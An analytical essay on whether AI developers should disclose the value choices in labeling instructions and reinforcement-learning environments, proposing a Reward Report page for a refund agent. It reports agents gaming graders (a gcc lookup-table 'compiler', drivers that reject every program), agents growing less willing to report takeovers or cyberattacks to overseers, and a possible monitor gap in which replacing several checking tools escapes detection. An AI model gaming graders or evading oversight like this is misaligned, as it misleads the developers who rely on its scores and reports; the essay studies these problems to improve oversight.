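Coyne suggests that labelers may often disagree partly because they are unsure whose judgment to apply. The evidence for this is thin. All 19 labelers who answered InstructGPT's survey thought their instructions were clear, although Coyne allows that labelers may be unable to put the problem into words. OpenAI's researchers also disagreed about summaries roughly as often as InstructGPT's labelers disagreed about outputs, and the researchers presumably knew whose judgment they were applying. Coyne calls for experiments on the effects of instructions. One way to test his idea would be to ask one group which answer best fits company policy and another which answer most people would find offensive.

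Coyne's criticism depended on OpenAI having published its materials. He quotes and compares the instruction to labelers, the screening rules and the researchers' account of their aims. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt make a more general argument in a philosophical paper on RLHF subtitled *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They argue that labelers should come from more varied backgrounds, and worry that they might prefer simple answers to scientific questions over adequate ones. That is a reasonable concern about RLHF in general, but Coyne can point to a particular sentence that OpenAI could have rewritten.

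Incomplete publication also weakened Coyne's case. He writes about the labels used to train the reward model but quotes a sentence from the instructions for final evaluations. The unpublished training instructions may have contained the same sentence, or they may have explained whose standards to apply.

Publication also gave critics no evident influence over the model. Coyne's paper appeared four years after InstructGPT's, long after OpenAI had moved on to other models. The evidence for the second premise is good if "dispute" means making a precise objection, but much weaker if it means getting a developer to change something.

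### A labeling guide based on OpenAI's

Publication also let other people reuse the instructions. In June 2023, Nathan Lambert wrote a guide for comparing two chatbot responses, which he said was "partially derived" from InstructGPT's public guidelines. The Super Data Science podcast episode *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF), with Dr. Nathan Lambert* introduces him as a researcher who had helped build an RLHF team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

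Under Lambert's guide, labelers rate on a scale from 1 to 8 which response is more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". This resembles OpenAI's principle of choosing the output you would rather receive from a customer assistant. It also avoids the ambiguity Coyne found in OpenAI's text, because labelers know to report their own preference.

Lambert left out OpenAI's separate criteria for truthfulness and harmlessness, and its rule for weighing them against helpfulness. If one response confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine and the other refers the user to a pharmacist, his guide gives the labeler no special reason to choose the referral. Anyone with both documents can see which of OpenAI's value choices he kept.

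OpenAI later deleted the full instructions. Lambert recovered them and now offers a copy on his book's website. Without that copy, outsiders would have only the excerpt in the paper.

### Value choices in tasks and in omissions

Gilbert and colleagues argue that choosing what to optimize, and how, often amounts to a political decision, because it can create risks for different groups of people. One of their examples is a navigation system, which suggests different routes depending on whether its designers want drivers to arrive sooner or use less fuel.

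Many graders involve little that people could reasonably dispute. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization of up to nine agents. Its 147 environments include tasks such as building a C compiler. A compiler should turn a program into code that does what the program specifies, whatever the developer's politics. Under a disclosure rule modeled on labeling instructions, developers would have little to disclose about such a task, unless the agent could also take actions such as deleting another person's files.

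The same project shows that leaving out a reward can be a value choice. Zarov and colleagues did not reward agents for reporting problems to humans outside the organization. In later tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but as training progressed they became less likely to report an attempted takeover or a cyberattack to a human overseer. In a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that the missing reward caused the declines, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

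An inspector could read every grader in that project without finding a line that discourages reporting. The inspector would have to check the environments as a group to notice that none of them rewards it. Labeling instructions had similar gaps, such as the missing rule about copying in 2019, but those were easier to notice in a page of English.

The third premise therefore holds for some environments. The analogy is strongest where an agent handles other people's money or information, or has to decide whether to stop, ask or report.

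### A research norm and a public commitment

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that early publication was only a research norm. Nobody seems to have defended this view publicly in those terms, but the history supports it. Most of the guidance appeared in papers to explain the experiments, and OpenAI later removed the fullest version of InstructGPT's instructions. Lambert's remark that such documents normally stay inside the lab also suggests publication was the exception.

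This is a good reply to anyone who accuses developers of breaking a promise. Anthropic's researchers did recommend in 2022 that developers routinely share alignment data, but a recommendation in a paper doesn't bind the company, let alone its competitors. The early cases show that developers could publish value choices and that outsiders could use what they published, but a duty to publish needs a further reason.

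One such reason is that people may be unable to see how an agent has treated them. Someone who got a bad answer from InstructGPT could read it. If a shop's agent opens an unrelated person's file while processing a customer's refund, that person probably won't find out, and the customer sees only that the money arrived. The people affected can't work out from their own experience what the agent learned to do, so they need an account of its training more than InstructGPT's users did. This argument would hold even if no developer had ever published labeling instructions.

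### Commercial secrecy

Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as "largely behind closed doors". Some developers want to keep their training priorities confidential, and developers that buy environments may lack permission to publish them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that data vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they buy.

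These are stronger reasons to withhold an environment than to withhold its value choices. A competitor would gain much more from a working copy of Slack than from learning that an agent loses half a point for opening a stranger's file. Before signing a contract, developers could also negotiate the right to describe a grader.

A full list of environments would still reveal which products a company plans to build. The company could address this by waiting to publish the list until the model is on sale. OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper about five weeks after it had made the models the default for its customers.

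### Models trained on published graders

Developers have a technical reason to hide some grading material. In many coding environments, the agent sees what the software should do but not the tests used to grade its code. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), hiding the tests stops the agent from writing code for the visible cases and makes it decide for itself what to check.

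In a compiler task run by Zarov and colleagues, agents had practice programs and an existing compiler, gcc, from which they could work out the answers. One agent ran gcc on the programs and stored the results in a table for its own "compiler" to look up. The environment renamed parts of each program and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but the table ignored those details and matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the researchers altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

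If developers publish test cases, later models may learn the answers from the internet. Models can also reason about grading they haven't been shown. OpenAI reports that during some reinforcement learning, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how their environments were rewarded and graded.

Publishing criteria is safer than publishing test cases. If an agent learns that it will lose points for opening unnecessary files and therefore doesn't open them, it is doing what the developer wants. The developer can keep the simulated customers and orders secret and generate new ones for each round. The developer should be more careful about revealing how the environment detects a violation, because an agent might learn to avoid only the folder that triggers the penalty.

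An agent could also learn to follow the published criteria only when it thinks a grader is present. Keeping the criteria secret offers limited protection against this, since an agent can often infer them from its scores.

### Too many environments and too much code

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert, 2022) favors documentation but concedes part of the objection from scale, calling it "unrealistic" to expect practitioners to spell out every possible way of representing a reward function.

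Environments also change quickly. During one training run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. They audited the environments every one to three days, and each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. A description written at the start of the run would have been wrong in many places by the end.

They grouped faults by type and counted the environments affected. They report, for example, that 60 environments revealed some form of the reference answer to the model. A developer could summarize value choices in the same way, by reporting how many environments penalize unnecessary access to personal records, how many give credit for asking permission, and how many ignore both. Readers would have learned from such counts that none of the Avalon environments rewarded external reporting.

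Even experts can miss what a grader rewards when they read its code. Zarov and colleagues found many types of fault only by watching what the agents did. In one task, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible cases in one group of tests expected the driver to reject a program. The three highest scores, between 0.71 and 0.76, came mostly from drivers that rejected everything, while the best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

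Developers could publish a few short descriptions of an agent's attempts with the score for each, alongside the code or instead of it. Readers who couldn't follow the code would understand these scores immediately. For a value choice, the most useful examples would be pairs in which the agent gets the same result in different ways.

### Security

Zarov and colleagues weigh the security objection in their safety statement. They accept that publishing their training recipe makes it easier for others to build more capable groups of agents, but they judge that letting more researchers study such groups is currently better for safety. They reserve the right to change their minds. Their model is well below the frontier in general capability, so a company with a stronger model could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

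They also describe their defenses and acknowledge a possible gap, which is that an agent that replaced several checking tools at once might escape detection during the task. They have not seen this happen and think a search of the logs would reveal it. A larger developer might not want to publish such a weakness while it still relies on the same defenses to train agents.

The case for secrecy depends on what is being disclosed. There is a case for withholding an environment that teaches an agent to break into computers, because publishing it could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the penalty for reading a customer's file, which couldn't help one. Even for the hacking environment, a developer could withhold the exercise and still publish the rule that an agent loses all credit for attacking a system outside it.

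### A one-page disclosure for the refund environment

Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports mainly for deployed systems that developers keep updating. One question in their example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 is which outputs would make the company take it offline. The six headings of a Reward Report also suit a training environment. The entries below are invented and use Grader B from the refund example.

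| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Built by an outside vendor. Used to train one customer-service model from March to June, in 0.2% of its attempts. Contact address for questions. |
| Optimization intent | Get customers the refunds they are owed without opening unnecessary records. The developer monitors waiting time but doesn't score it. |
| Institutional interface | Affects customers, the shop, and other people whose records the agent can open. Assumes British consumer law. The vendor proposed the penalties and the developer approved them without consulting customers. |
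| Implementation | 1 point for a completed refund, minus 0.5 for opening an unnecessary record; 0.6 for ending with a request for permission. Only the order page counts as necessary. Full text of the training prompt attached. |
| Evaluation | Refund using the order page: 1. Refund after reading other files: 0.5. Request for permission: 0.6. Known problem: an agent that checks for earlier fraud loses half a point. |
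| System maintenance | Penalty raised from 0.3 to 0.5 in April, because reading other files had scored higher than asking permission. Next review in September. |

The Reward Reports template covers how designers scaled the parts of a reward, so a full entry would also explain why asking is worth 0.6. It also covers which measures they left out of the reward and why, so the developer would have to justify monitoring the customer's waiting time without scoring it. The training prompt and the environment's share of training are additions to the template, included because both can affect what a model learns.

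Readers can object to this page without running any code. A consumer group might argue that 0.6 makes the agent too quick to hand work back to a manager. A privacy campaigner might argue that an agent should get nothing, rather than half a point, for a refund made after reading strangers' files. The shop might want the fraud check to count as necessary. Each can point to the line they would change, as critics of LaMDA's and Sparrow's rules could.

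The page is still only the developer's account of its environment. Someone would have to check that the grader works as described, and that the developer hasn't written pages only for the environments that reflect well on it.

### What each form of disclosure lets outsiders verify

| Form | What outsiders can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The score for any attempt, and the effect of changing a penalty | Whether the release is complete, and how much each environment was used |
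| Sampled release | The same for the sample, and roughly how common a choice is | Rare choices, and whether the sample is representative |
| Published rubrics | Which criteria the developer endorses, and whether they conflict | Whether the grader applies them as written |
| Confidential review | Who reviewed the environments and what they reported | The value choices themselves, unless the reviewer may describe them |

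Full release permits the most thorough checks, but the objections about contracts, leaked answers and security also apply to it most strongly.

Disclosing a sample of training environments avoids much of the burden of disclosing them all, provided the developer doesn't choose the sample. Suppose 10% of a very large set of environments give an agent no credit for asking permission. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of them with probability $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. If only one environment in 1,000 had this feature, the probability would be about 3%. A random sample is therefore likely to show a developer's usual practice but likely to miss an isolated bad decision.

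Published rubrics are the closest equivalent to the old labeling instructions and have the same weakness, because a model that grades with a rubric may interpret it in unexpected ways. Sodhi and colleagues' method could extract rubrics from reward models that never had one. But judges using the rubrics extracted from the reward model based on ordinary users agreed with that model only about 76% of the time. Publishing such a rubric would be informative, but it would leave many of the reward model's choices unexplained.

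A confidential reviewer can see material a developer would never publish, such as hidden tests and security defenses, and check whether a public account is complete. But a developer chooses reviewers for the problems it already has in mind. A company worried about sandbox escapes would be unlikely to hire someone like Coyne, who wanted to know whose idea of harm the labelers should apply.

The forms work better together. A developer could publish a page like the one above for every environment in which an agent handles other people's money or personal records, or must decide when to ask or report. An outside reviewer with access to the full set could then check that no such environment was missing, compare a random sample of the pages with the graders, and publish the number of mismatches.
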